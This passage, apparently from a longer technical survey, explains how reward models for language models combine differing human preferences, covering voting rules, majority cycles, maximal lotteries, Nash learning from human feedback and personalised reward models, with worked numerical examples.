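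A lottery replaces the single collective ranking with probabilities. The simplest version picks a rater at random and follows that person's ranking, which in the colour example gives blue 60% of the time and red 40%. Whoever is picked, the result respects unanimity and independence, and nobody is certain to be picked. But a rater with very unusual tastes will sometimes decide the answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prefer maximal lotteries, which always choose blue here because a majority prefers it to each of the other colours. When a lottery does leave the answer to chance, two people who ask the same question may get different answers for no reason connected with either of them. Conitzer and colleagues see some merit in this for controversial questions, where always giving the same answer would leave out considerations on one side.

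### The case for choosing the rule openly

Each way out has a price, so someone has to decide which price to pay, and the choice can determine the result. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 people and three options:

| Number of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Each option wins under a different well-known voting rule. The Borda count puts C first, with 25 points to 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first-place votes, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs starts from the majority preferences, which form a cycle here (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). To break the cycle, it drops the narrowest majority, A's 12 to 11 win over B, and puts B first.

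Conitzer and colleagues want developers to combine preferences in a separate step, using a rule they have chosen and can defend, instead of letting the loss function determine the rule. They expect this to make the system fairer and more widely accepted.

In one version of their proposal, a jury of raters ranks the same set of answers, a stated rule merges the rankings, and the reward model learns from the merged ranking. Another version starts with what is in effect a reward model conditioned on each rater's features. Developers choose a sample of features representative of the people the system will affect, predict a score for each set of features, and combine the scores by a stated formula. They can later change the formula and keep the model of individual preferences.

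Even for simple ratings, the formula used to combine them affects whether a rater can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three people honestly rate an answer 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. The average is 5, but the first person can lower it to 4, closer to their own view, by reporting a 0. The median is 6 in both cases, so the exaggeration gains them nothing.

Both versions have drawbacks. A jury uses several people's time on each prompt, so the same budget covers fewer prompts. Predicted scores can be wrong, especially for kinds of people who are rare among the raters, and averaging them assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's. Choosing a rule openly doesn't determine which rule is right, but it gives people something specific to object to.

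Mishra more modestly proposes that developers state their voting rule in the model card, the document that describes a model's training and limits. Otherwise, two companies whose raters have the same preferences could produce models that behave differently, and an auditor would not know why. The ranking also depends on how developers sample the pairs and, as Stanford warns, on which raters judge which pairs, so a useful disclosure would have to cover both as well as name the rule, such as Borda count.

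## Majority cycles and why no single score can represent them

Suppose that three people rank three answers to a prompt:

| Person | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These 2-to-1 majorities form a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle. (The proof of Arrow's theorem used the same profile, with groups in place of persons.) To match all three majorities, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A. This is impossible, because if A scores above B and B above C, then A also scores above C.

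Each person's ranking is careful and consistent, and the cycle appears only in the majority vote. More data would not remove it, because a population of millions with a third of its people holding each ranking has the same cycle.

The standard pooled reward model gives the three answers equal scores because each has a Borda count of ½. It therefore predicts 50% for every comparison, when the actual shares are 67% and 33%. A tie may be fair, but even a tiny accidental difference in scores would lead a policy that maximizes the score to give everyone the same answer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues produced this effect with Gemma 2 2b, a small language model, and 2,048 simulated comparisons from a population with cyclic preferences among red, green and blue. After standard training, the policy always answered green, although two thirds of the population preferred one of the other colours to green,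 and always answering red or blue would have been no better.

### When scores can match the majorities

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when answers can be scored so that the one a majority prefers in each pair has the higher score. They do not assume the Bradley–Terry formula. If no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The argument above shows that a cycle rules them out. If there is no cycle, the answers can be ranked so that each beats all those below it, and any scores that decrease down the ranking will work.

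Checking answers three at a time is enough to tell whether there is a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If D beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle of three. If B beats D, then A, B and D form one. The same argument shows that any longer cycle also contains a cycle of three.

The theorem is about whether suitable scores exist, and training may still miss them. In the earlier example with five people and three colours, the majorities form no cycle, so suitable scores exist, but a pooled model follows the Borda count and puts red above blue anyway. A different training procedure could fix that. When there is a cycle, no loss function, dataset or larger model can help as long as each answer gets one score for everybody. (A conditioned model doesn't face this obstacle, because it can give each of the three people separate scores.)

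### Why more answers make a cycle more likely

To estimate how often cycles occur, Liu and colleagues need a model of how people form their rankings. In the simplest one, which social choice theorists call impartial culture, each rater picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely.

With three raters and three answers, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible profiles. A cycle occurs only when the raters hold the three rankings in the table above, in any order, or the three reversed rankings. That makes 6 + 6 = 12 profiles, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 1 in 18.

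A larger set of answers can be divided into separate groups of three. Each group independently has a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle, so the chance that no group has one is (17/18)^(n/3) for n answers. The chance that at least one group has a cycle is therefore about 44% for 30 answers, 85% for 100 and over 99% for 300. The chance of any cycle is higher still, because answers from different groups can also form cycles. Liu and colleagues prove that with three or more raters, the chance of a cycle approaches one exponentially as the number of answers grows.

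Adding raters has no such effect. If there are three answers and all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a cycle rises from 5.6% with three raters to about 8.8% with a very large number, according to the normal approximation used in the proof.

Real raters don't pick rankings at random, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to a model that gives each answer a positive weight, with higher weights for better answers. A rater draws the first-place answer with probability proportional to its weight, then draws second place from the remaining answers in the same way, and so on. If the weights stay within fixed limits, the chance of a cycle still approaches one as the number of answers grows, but the guarantee becomes very weak. When the best answer has twice the weight of the worst, the guaranteed chance reaches 50% only at about 29,000 answers for three raters and about 17 million for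 five. The true probabilities could be much higher, since these are lower bounds.

In this second model, all raters draw their rankings from the same distribution, and the chance that one answer ranks above another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. A single score therefore fits the population as a whole perfectly, and the cycles arise because a few raters are a small sample. For a fixed set of answers with different weights, hiring enough raters would make the cycles disappear. The theorem is thus a better description of small panels judging many answers than of a society with deep disagreements. The cycle in the three-person profile, by contrast, would survive any number of raters if the population were split evenly among those rankings.

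Liu and colleagues also report that if the shares of people who hold each of the six possible rankings of three answers are chosen at random, about 6% of the resulting populations have a cycle. This figure avoids the sampling problem, but real populations are not split at random either. Single-peaked preferences, such as preferences for answers near a favourite length, never produce a cycle among an odd number of raters, however many answers there are.

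The near-certainty of a cycle matters less for the policy than whether there is a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. Thirty answers contain 4,060 groups of three, and one cycle among three bad answers that the policy would never give does no harm. Under the same assumptions, the chance of a Condorcet winner also falls to zero as the number of answers n grows, but much more slowly than the chance of having no cycle. With three raters it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many answers make it about ten times smaller.

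### Cycles in real preferences

Evidence from elections suggests that cycles are uncommon when there are few options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) cites a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that cycles can occur but are probably not widespread. The paper also calls it highly unrealistic to assume that all rankings are equally likely, and cites an argument that this assumption greatly underestimates how often a Condorcet winner exists.

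The number of options still matters under more realistic assumptions. Brandl and colleagues report simulations with 15 voters whose preferences followed a spatial model common in political science. A Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options, but in only 59% with fifty. Fifteen voters cannot tie, and without ties a missing winner implies a cycle, so at least 41% of the elections with fifty options contained one. A language model can easily write fifty different answers, which is more options than most ballots have. Many of those answers would be close variants, however, and it is unclear whether people's preferences among them resemble preferences among politicians.

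Comparable counts for chatbot answers are hard to find. To observe a cycle, researchers need several people to compare every pair among the same three answers, so a dataset with only one pair per prompt cannot show a cycle. For now, the claim that cycles are common in chatbot preferences is based on mathematical models.

### How a reward model's representation can hide a cycle

A reward model scores each answer from a numerical representation of it, so two answers with the same representation get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that this can affect whether the model encounters a cycle.

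Their example has the same majorities as the three-person profile. Suppose that A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and C has (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature must give A and C the same score, so it predicts a 50% chance for each, when C wins 67% of the time. A model that uses both features can give all three answers different scores, but those scores still cannot fit the cycle. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 67% win rate requires a score gap of log 2, about 0.69. The gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A must add up to zero, but the win rates require three gaps of 0.69, which add up to 2.08.

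Dong and colleagues split the avoidable part of the loss into two terms:

total excess loss = embedding loss + agreement cost

The embedding loss arises when the representation leaves out differences between answers. The agreement cost arises when the representation preserves preferences that no single score can reproduce. In the example, the best fit has an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison whether the representation has one feature or two. Adding the second feature changes all of this loss from embedding loss to agreement cost without reducing the total.

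The researchers also measured both terms on joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgments of chatbot conversations. As they added dimensions to the representation, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate size. Cycles alone can't explain why the total rose beyond that size. A model can give new features zero weight, so with the best possible fit, adding them would never raise the total. The rise must be partly due to how the scores were fitted or to restrictions on them.

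Nor does a rising agreement cost show that majority cycles are common. The cost is also positive when the majorities are in order but their sizes don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula. This was the case in the earlier Borda count example, where no three scores could reproduce all the win rates. What the paper adds is mainly a warning about diagnosis: if a larger model still predicts pooled preferences badly, it may already understand the answers well enough, and the remaining error may come from having to give them one score each. (The paper's summary of the theorem by Liu and colleagues says that cycles become near-certain as the number of raters grows. The theorem is about the number of answers.)

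### Training against win rates instead of scores

One way to represent a cycle is to compare answers in pairs instead of scoring each one. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, uses a preference model that takes a prompt and two answers and predicts how often people would choose one answer over the other. Because it makes a separate prediction for each pair, it can represent A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A.

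Win rates alone don't identify a best answer, so training takes the form of a game between two policies. Each writes an answer to the same prompt, and the preference model predicts which one people would prefer. The aim is to find the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

Here π is the policy in training, π′ is the opponent, and P is the predicted win rate averaged over the two policies' answers. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, which in this game means a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policies close to the original language model, but the theoretical results below are for the game without that penalty.

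Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the solution is a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over answers that no other distribution beats in expected majority comparison. The proof assumes that people who are indifferent between two answers pick one at random.

For the three-person profile, let p_A, p_B and p_C be the lottery's probabilities of giving each answer. Each majority has a margin of one vote. Against a rival that always answers A, the lottery wins by one vote when it draws C and loses by one when it draws B, so its expected margin is p_C − p_B. Against a rival that always answers B the margin is p_A − p_C, and against one that always answers C it is p_B − p_A. None of these may be negative, so p_C ≥ p_B ≥ p_A ≥ p_C, which means each probability is one third.

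Each person then has an equal chance of getting their first, second or last choice. If the policy always gave answer A, person 1 would always get their first choice and person 2 their last. The lottery doesn't improve the average result, but it gives everyone the same chances. It is still a poor outcome if each answer affects only the person who asked, because a conditioned model could give all three people their first choice.

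In the experiment with cyclic colour preferences, Maura-Rivero and colleagues also trained a copy of the language model with a method from the same family as Nash learning. The copy gave each colour about 33% of the time, as the theory predicts. This was an easy case, with a single prompt and three one-word answers. A chatbot would have to find the right mixture of an enormous number of possible texts.

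### When majorities are unequal

In a cycle of three, the lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. It is uniform in the three-person profile only because all the margins are the same. In the 23-person example that Conitzer and colleagues use to compare voting rules, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3, and C beats A by 7, so the lottery chooses B with probability 7/11, A with 3/11 and C with 1/11. C is chosen least often even though it has the biggest win and comes first under the Borda count. B is chosen most often because A, the only answer that beats it, does so by 1 vote and loses to C by 7.

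Maximal lotteries handle near-copies better than the Borda count does. If someone adds a slight variant of C to the three-person profile and everyone ranks it next to C, the two versions share C's one-third probability, and A and B keep one third each. Brandl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule that has this property, always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, and picks the same lottery for a merged group if it would pick that lottery for each of the two separate groups.

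Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say that maximal lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives "in a probabilistic sense", which is weaker than Arrow's condition. In the three-person profile without C, A beats B by 2 to 1, so the lottery always picks A. With C present, the lottery is equally likely to pick A or B, although nobody's preference between those two has changed.

### What happens to minorities

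Liu and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to preserve minority preferences, because a policy that gives several answers can satisfy more than one group. They prove that, without ties, the policy varies its answers only if there is no Condorcet winner, so a cycle among some of the answers is not enough. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. The policy then gives the fourth answer every time, even though nearly half of people prefer each of the others to it.

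Even when the policy varies its answers, the variety may be small. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with up to 30 options in which maximal lotteries gave fewer than four of them a positive probability on average. They note that people may accept a lottery more readily for a frequently repeated decision, such as where colleagues have lunch, because good and bad draws even out. A user who asks a chatbot a question once gets a single draw, even if the chatbot answers that question thousands of times.

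Most importantly, the preference model is still pooled. It predicts how many people prefer an answer, but not which people or how strongly. In the college admissions example, 80% of users prefer the answer without the paragraph on the Pell Grant, so Nash learning would always leave it out, even for the students who need the money. Where 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a cycle is impossible because there are only two options. Nash learning would give everybody the direct answer, just as a policy trained with a pooled reward model would.

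## What conditioning on the user changes, and what data it needs

Pooled scores, voting rules and lotteries all produce one result for the whole population. If R₁ to Rₙ are the rankings of n people, pooling turns them into a single ranking R:

pooled: (R₁, …, Rₙ) → R

An ideal conditioned model would instead give each person a separate ranking, identical to the one that person holds:

conditioned: (R₁, …, Rₙ) → (R₁, …, Rₙ)

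The ranking that person 1 receives depends only on person 1's preferences. As a rule for combining everybody's preferences, this would be a dictatorship, which meets all of Arrow's other conditions. A dictatorship would be unacceptable in an election, but it does no harm here as long as person 1 decides only what person 1 reads. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to conditioning because conditioning never produces a collective ranking.

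With conditioning, person 1 in the three-person profile always gets A, person 2 gets B and person 3 gets C. The maximal lottery gave each of them their first choice one time in three. In the 23-person example from Conitzer and colleagues, no option is the first choice of more than nine people. Conditioning gives all 23 their first choice, and nobody has to pick a voting rule.

Conditioning on the user also removes the need to compare how strongly different people feel. In the Pell Grant example, showing the paragraph only to the 20% of applicants who gain 10 from it gives an average benefit of 2, compared with 1.2 for showing it to everyone. The system has to identify which applicants want the paragraph, but it doesn't have to determine whether one applicant's gain of 10 outweighs another's loss of 1.

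All this takes four things for granted:

- The system can give different people different answers.
- Each person's preferences are coherent, with no cycles of their own.
- The system has enough data on each person. Someone who picks their preferred answer 80% of the time would have to judge the same pair five times before the majority of their choices was right with 94% probability.
- An answer affects only the person who receives it.

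### The argument for personalised preferences

Gârbacea first claims that no way of combining differing preferences is neutral between values, which requires none of the four assumptions. Gârbacea then argues that a pooled model serves an average user who may not exist, and serves some real users badly in several ways at once. If tastes in formality, detail and style are independent and users split 60 to 40 on each, a model that follows the majority on all three suits 22% of people completely and gets all three wrong for 6%.

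This step assumes that people have coherent preferences. One objection is that preferences shift with mood and framing. Gârbacea replies that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, while others, such as tolerance for risk, should depend on the situation. That seems right, but it makes the data problem harder, because the model has to learn what a person wants in each kind of situation.

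Gârbacea then calls personalisation a "genuine Pareto improvement", meaning that people with minority preferences gain and the majority loses nothing. This needs separate answers, no effects on others and enough data. The last of these is the weak point, even in the simple case where 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. The table gives the share of each group that receives the kind of answer it prefers:

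| System | Prefer direct answers | Prefer caveats | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Conditioned, infers the preference correctly 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Conditioned, infers it correctly 70% of the time | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Both conditioned systems do better overall, but each does worse for the majority because it sometimes mistakes a majority user for a minority one. The system could protect the majority by departing from the pooled answer only when the user is very likely to be in the minority, but this would leave more minority users with the wrong answer. Gârbacea suggests that the system should ask the user when it is uncertain, which avoids the mistake but takes some of the user's time. So the majority would lose nothing if the system had complete information about everyone's preferences, but a real system will usually have to satisfy the majority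 somewhat less in order to satisfy the minority more.

Gârbacea answers the objection that most people are already satisfied with pooled models by arguing that they have never had a personalised one to compare. This is a fair point, but it also means that satisfaction figures are not evidence for personalisation. When participants in the memory study compared personalised answers with plain ones, they chose the plain ones slightly more often.

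Gârbacea turns the assumption about effects on others into a restriction on what a model may adapt to each user. The model may adapt style, tone and emphasis, because these mainly affect the user. Its standards for factual accuracy and for avoiding harm to third parties should stay the same for everyone.

### Two sources of error

A conditioned model can fail because it misjudges who the user is or what they need, or because it knows this and still predicts the wrong preference. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates these errors. They treat a prompt as an incomplete description of what someone wants, which a context z would help to complete. The context might be a user profile or the purpose of the request. Let p_z be the probability of context z given the prompt, and D_z the difference in value between two answers in that context. The difference given the prompt alone is the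 average over contexts:

D = Σ p_z D_z

The model has its own estimates of these quantities, written with hats, and combines them in the same way. Subtracting its total from the true one, and adding and subtracting Σ p_z D̂_z, gives:

D − D̂ = Σ p_z (D_z − D̂_z) + Σ (p_z − p̂_z) D̂_z

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so:

|D − D̂| ≤ Σ p_z |D_z − D̂_z| + Σ |p_z − p̂_z| |D̂_z|

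The first sum is the error in predicting preferences given the context, and the second comes from inferring the context. If the user has one definite context c and the model settles on ĉ, the bound becomes:

|D_c − D̂_ĉ| ≤ |D_c − D̂_c| + |D̂_c − D̂_ĉ|

Suppose that a user who likes caveats values the direct answer 2 less than the careful one, so D_c is −2. The model estimates −1.5 for people with this taste and +1.8 for people who like direct answers. If it recognises the user's taste, its error is 0.5. If it takes the user for someone who likes direct answers, its error is 3.8, of which 3.3 comes from the wrong inference. On a pair that both kinds of people judge alike, the same mistake would cost nothing. (The general version of the bound can be too pessimistic here. If both contexts favor an answer by 3 and each probability is off by 0.3, the second sum is 1.8, although the prediction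 is exactly right.)

At one extreme, there is no context, so the model has nothing to infer and all the error is in predicting preferences from the prompt, as in an ordinary pooled reward model. At the other, the context is "The preferred response is" followed by the text of that response, which makes prediction trivial but makes inferring the context as hard as writing the best answer.

Useful contexts lie between these extremes. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that moving from one extreme to the other gradually trades prediction error for inference error, and their experiments give some support for this. Models predicted preferences best from a criterion written for the specific request, less well from a scenario, and least well from one user profile applied to every request. For an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, the criterion might be that the essay uses verified nutritional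 facts, and the scenario might be that a high school student is finishing a project for a nutrition class. The criterion is more informative, but someone has to supply or infer a new one for every request, whereas a profile can be reused. The system knows a user's account number for certain, but can't use it to predict preferences until that user has made some choices.

If models can predict preferences well from a given context, developers might gain more by paying raters to write down the context than by paying them to rank more answers to ambiguous prompts. The bound doesn't show that this would work. It also measures error against the average value across contexts, which standard training doesn't estimate, as the Borda theorem showed.

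### What anonymous comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every deterministic algorithm that learns scores from anonymous comparisons will rank average values incorrectly for some population, even with unlimited data. Their proof concerns people who always choose the answer they value more. For example, the applicants who want the Pell Grant paragraph would make the same choices if they gained only 2 from it instead of 10, but showing it to everyone would then do harm on average (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4). The algorithm must therefore give the same ranking in both cases and be wrong in one of them.

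Choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model contain some information about strength of preference, but Shirali and colleagues show that it is not enough to determine which answer people value more on average. In one of their examples, 90% of people value answer y₂ 0.5 more than y₁, and the other 10% find y₂ offensive and value it 10.5 less. Answer y₂ wins 56% of comparisons, although its average value is 0.6 lower. It would also win 56% if everyone valued it about 0.24 more than y₁.

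In their general proof, they dilute a population by multiplying everyone's values by a number γ and adding people who are indifferent between all answers until the original group makes up 1/γ of the total. As γ grows, the average values stay the same, but the choices get closer to coin flips. If everyone in the original population values a at 1 more than b, a wins 73% of comparisons before dilution, 55% with γ = 10, and 50.5% with γ = 100. If the original population prefers b instead, a's win rate approaches 50% from below. To do better than chance in both cases with a fixed amount of data, an algorithm would have to choose a more than half the time and b more than half the time on practically identical data.

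Weaker guarantees are possible. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Nash learning always achieves at least a certain fraction of the best attainable average value. The fraction is proportional to 1/β, where β measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value. This guarantee covers the population as a whole, but *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey and Tamez, 2026) points out that it doesn't extend to subgroups. If the groups don't overlap, developers can solve the problem separately for each one, but they need to know which group each person belongs to.

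A system that answers each user separately needs only that user's ranking of the answers, not the population's average values. Anonymous data cannot supply that ranking either, because nothing in it links choices made by the same person.

### What a second choice by the same rater adds

Linking even two judgments to the same person helps. The 73% to 27% split discussed earlier fits both a population in which each person picks y₁ 73% of the time and one in which 73% of people always pick it and the rest never do. Two different people judging the pair disagree 2 × 0.73 × 0.27 = 39% of the time in either population. If the same person judges it twice, they contradict themselves 39% of the time in the first population and never in the second.

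Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a formula. Code the two possible choices as +1 and −1, and let m be one person's average choice, μ the average of m over all people, and τ its variance between people. The product of two choices is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, so the chance of disagreement is (1 − the expected product)/2. The expected product is μ² for two different people and μ² + τ for one person asked twice. Subtracting gives:

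disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = τ/2

So τ measures the stable part of the disagreement, the part that conditioning can use. It is 0 in the first population above and about 0.79 in the second. The formula assumes that a rater's two judgments are independent given the rater's tastes. Raters who remember their earlier choice and repeat it will seem to have more stable preferences than they do.

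A 50–50 split can also arise when nobody has a preference and the form makes them choose anyway. Repeating the question cannot distinguish these people from people who waver between the answers, but offering a "no preference" option can. Saravanan and colleagues propose personalising when people disagree stably, averaging out the noise when they waver, and asking the user or abstaining when they have no preference. In simulations with 512 anonymous choices per question, a method that used only those choices did little better than chance at picking the right strategy. It became reliable when it also had up to 64 repeated judgments and 64 judgments with the "no preference" option, but not when it had only one of these two kinds of judgment. The simulations followed the theory's assumptions exactly, so real raters would probably be harder to classify.

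Asking raters to judge every pair twice would be impractical, but Shirali and colleagues show that two different comparisons by the same rater can be enough to estimate how much preferences vary between people. They train a model to predict the chance that one person makes a given combination of choices in two comparisons, then query it with the same comparison entered twice. If p is the chance that a person picks y₁, this gives the population averages of p² and p(1 − p). Their sum is the average of p, and subtracting the square of that average from the average of p² gives the variance of p between people.

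For example, if half of people pick y₁ 90% of the time and half pick it 10% of the time, the average of p² is 0.41, the average of p is 0.5, and the variance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. If everyone picks it 50% of the time, the variance is 0. Converting this into the variance in how much people value the answers requires an approximation, which can be rough. In the first case it gives 2.56, while the true figure is 4.83. The approximation still helped in a small simulation. Ordinary direct preference optimization favored a compromise between three types of user, but after a correction based on the variance, the policy favored the answers with the highest average value.

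If every type of user judges every pair, the average can be recovered exactly under the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that all types pick a, divided by the chance that all pick b, is e raised to the sum of their value differences. Suppose one type values a at 3 more than b and another values it at 1 less. When the two agree, they pick a about 7.4 times (e²) as often as b, so the sum is 2 and the average is 1. But they agree on only 29% of judgments, and the rest go unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, a loss that trains the policy directly can reliably find the best policy for the average only if it ignores every pair on which the types disagree. They suggest that it may be more practical to train a reward model for each type and average the scores, which would make conditioning a step towards a better pooled model.

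### What methods for anonymous data can still recover

Suppose that half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if people were spread equally over all six possible rankings. In both cases, anonymous pairwise comparisons show that people disagree, but not which preferences occur together in the same person.

This limitation applies to distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a range of values, and to methods that learn a collection of reward functions so that the share of functions that score one answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proves that the number of functions needed for an error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, so the collection can be small. But two functions, one for each ranking in the first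 population, would also match every pair in the second, where together they would represent only a third of the people.

Asking raters to pick the best of all three answers can separate the two populations without identifying anyone, because B never wins in the first population and wins a third of the time in the second. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves more generally that, if people's values for the answers follow a joint normal distribution, best-of-three choices can determine the correlations between those values, while pairwise choices cannot. Each best-of-three choice shows that the same person prefers one answer to both of the others.

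Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, search for each group's reward function directly. Their method starts with many random candidates and puts the comparisons in random order. It keeps the candidates that agree with the first comparison, then those that also agree with the second, and so on, skipping any comparison that would eliminate every remaining candidate. Different orders favor different candidates, so repeating the process with new orders produces a varied set. The method then slightly alters the selected candidates and selects again.

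The researchers prove that, without noise, the best policy for each group is Pareto optimal, meaning here that no other policy satisfies all the same comparisons and more. But a Pareto optimal policy need not be the best one for any group. If one group prefers a to b and c to d, and another group has the opposite preferences, a policy that ranks a above b and d above c is also Pareto optimal, although it matches neither group. Noise is also a problem, because the method cannot distinguish a careless choice from a minority's preference. People who repeat only about two thirds of their own choices would introduce many such errors.

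In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) use anonymous data to learn how tastes tend to differ, then ask each new user a few questions. For every comparison in the data, they subtract the numerical representation of the rejected option from that of the chosen one. They find the main directions in which these differences vary, and treat each direction, and its opposite, as possible tastes. A new user's choices determine how much weight each taste gets.

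They tested this on simulated control tasks, where each simulated user cared about a single goal, and compared it with a version that knew which rater had made each choice in the training data. The table shows how often each model predicted a user's choices correctly:

| Task | Pooled model | Anonymous training data | Raters identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm to one of four targets | 55% | 94% | 93% |
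| Driving on a highway | 70% | 79% | 85% |
| Controlling a humanoid body | 76% | 78% | 88% |
| Doing one of four kitchen tasks | 55% | 72% | 78% |

Anonymous data look fairly good by this measure. The gap between anonymous and identified data was much larger when Kalra and colleagues trained policies on the scores. On four kitchen tasks, the robot did what the user wanted 66% of the time when the training data identified the raters, 5% when they did not, and never with the pooled model. The first two versions also learned their representations in different ways, which may explain part of the gap between them. Both needed choices from the new user, and the system had to know that those choices came from the same person.

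## How a reward model is given information about the user

A conditioned reward model needs some record of the user and a formula for how that record changes the scores. It also needs a way to train its shared part on many raters, and a way to add users who were not among them.

### Shared features with personal weights

In one of the simplest designs, an answer has the same features for everybody, and users differ only in how much weight they give each feature. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, calculate the score as

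r(x, y, u) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers describing the answer, and w_u is a list of the same length for user u. The dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. Suppose there are two features, which happen to correspond to directness and caution:

| Answer | Directness | Caution | Score for user 1, weights (1, 0.5) | Score for user 2, weights (0.2, 1.4) |
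|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Careful | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, user 1 would pick the direct answer over the careful one 82% of the time, and user 2 would pick the careful one 73% of the time.

Training requires each comparison to be labeled with a code for its rater, which can be anonymous. Training adjusts φ and all the raters' weights together to reduce the usual loss, so nobody has to name the features, and raters don't have to explain their choices. In their experiments, Barreto and colleagues gave the small language model Gemma 1.1 2B one output per feature instead of the usual single score. Almost all the parameters belong to φ, and each rater adds only one weight per feature.

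To add a new user, developers keep φ fixed and fit only w_u to that person's choices. This is an ordinary logistic regression, a well-understood problem in which the fit cannot get stuck in a local optimum. One step of it changes the weights as follows:

w_u ← w_u + η (1 − p) (φ(chosen) − φ(rejected))

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the user's choice, and η is the step size. Suppose that a new user starts with weights (1, 1), which predict a 73% chance of picking the direct answer, and that η is 0.2:

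| The user's choice | Chosen minus rejected features | Probability the model gave it | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful answer over direct answer | (−2, 1) | 27% | (0.71, 1.15) |
| More cautious of two equally direct answers | (0, 1) | 76% | (0.71, 1.19) |
| Careful over direct, on another prompt | (−2, 1) | 45% | (0.49, 1.31) |

After these three choices, the model gives the careful answer a 58% chance. The second choice barely changed the weights because the model had already predicted it. A full regression would repeat these steps until the weights stopped changing, but here they would keep growing because larger weights in the right direction always fit these three choices better. An answer that wins every comparison caused the same problem in the Borda proof. With so few choices, developers need a small penalty on the weights or a rule for stopping early.

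A model with too few features cannot distinguish people with different tastes. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many can turn into a separate reward model for each rater and learn little that helps with new users. Models of this type are also called low-rank, because a table of every user's score for every answer would have a rank no higher than the number of features.

### Prototypes and ideal points

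A weighted feature has a limitation if the feature is something like length. A positive weight means that longer is always better, and a negative weight means that shorter is always better, so a user who wants about 100 words fits neither. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, instead give each user an ideal point and score an answer by how close it comes:

r(x, y, u) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖²

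The function f places answers in a space where similar answers are close together, and a_u is the user's ideal. (The original formula has no minus sign and treats smaller values as better.) To avoid having to learn a separate ideal for each person from scratch, the model builds everyone's ideal from the same K prototypes:

a_u = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose, for simplicity, that only length matters and the prototypes are 50 and 250 words. A user with weights of 75% and 25% has an ideal of 100 words and prefers a 60-word answer to a 180-word one. With the weights reversed, the ideal is 200 words and the user prefers the 180-word answer. Preferences like these are single-peaked, so majority voting on them avoids Arrow's theorem.

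However, no mixture of these prototypes produces an ideal of 400 words, because a weighted average always lies between the values it averages. In the full model, f can stretch and bend the space, so the limit is harder to see, but every user's ideal must still lie among the prototypes. In exchange for this limit, only K weights need to be learned per person. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing K by testing on held-out data, since a more varied population needs more prototypes.

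In a second version, each prototype is a function that gives a different ideal for each prompt. The model can then represent a user who wants short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine, if some mixture of the prototypes follows this pattern.

Training fits f and the prototypes to all raters' comparisons, and fits each rater's weights to that rater's comparisons alone. For a new user, only the weights change. Before the user has made any choices, the system can use the average weights of earlier users.

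### Embeddings trained together with the model

Li, Lipton and Liu (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, put fewer restrictions on how users can differ. Each rater has an embedding, a vector of learned numbers with a common part and a personal part:

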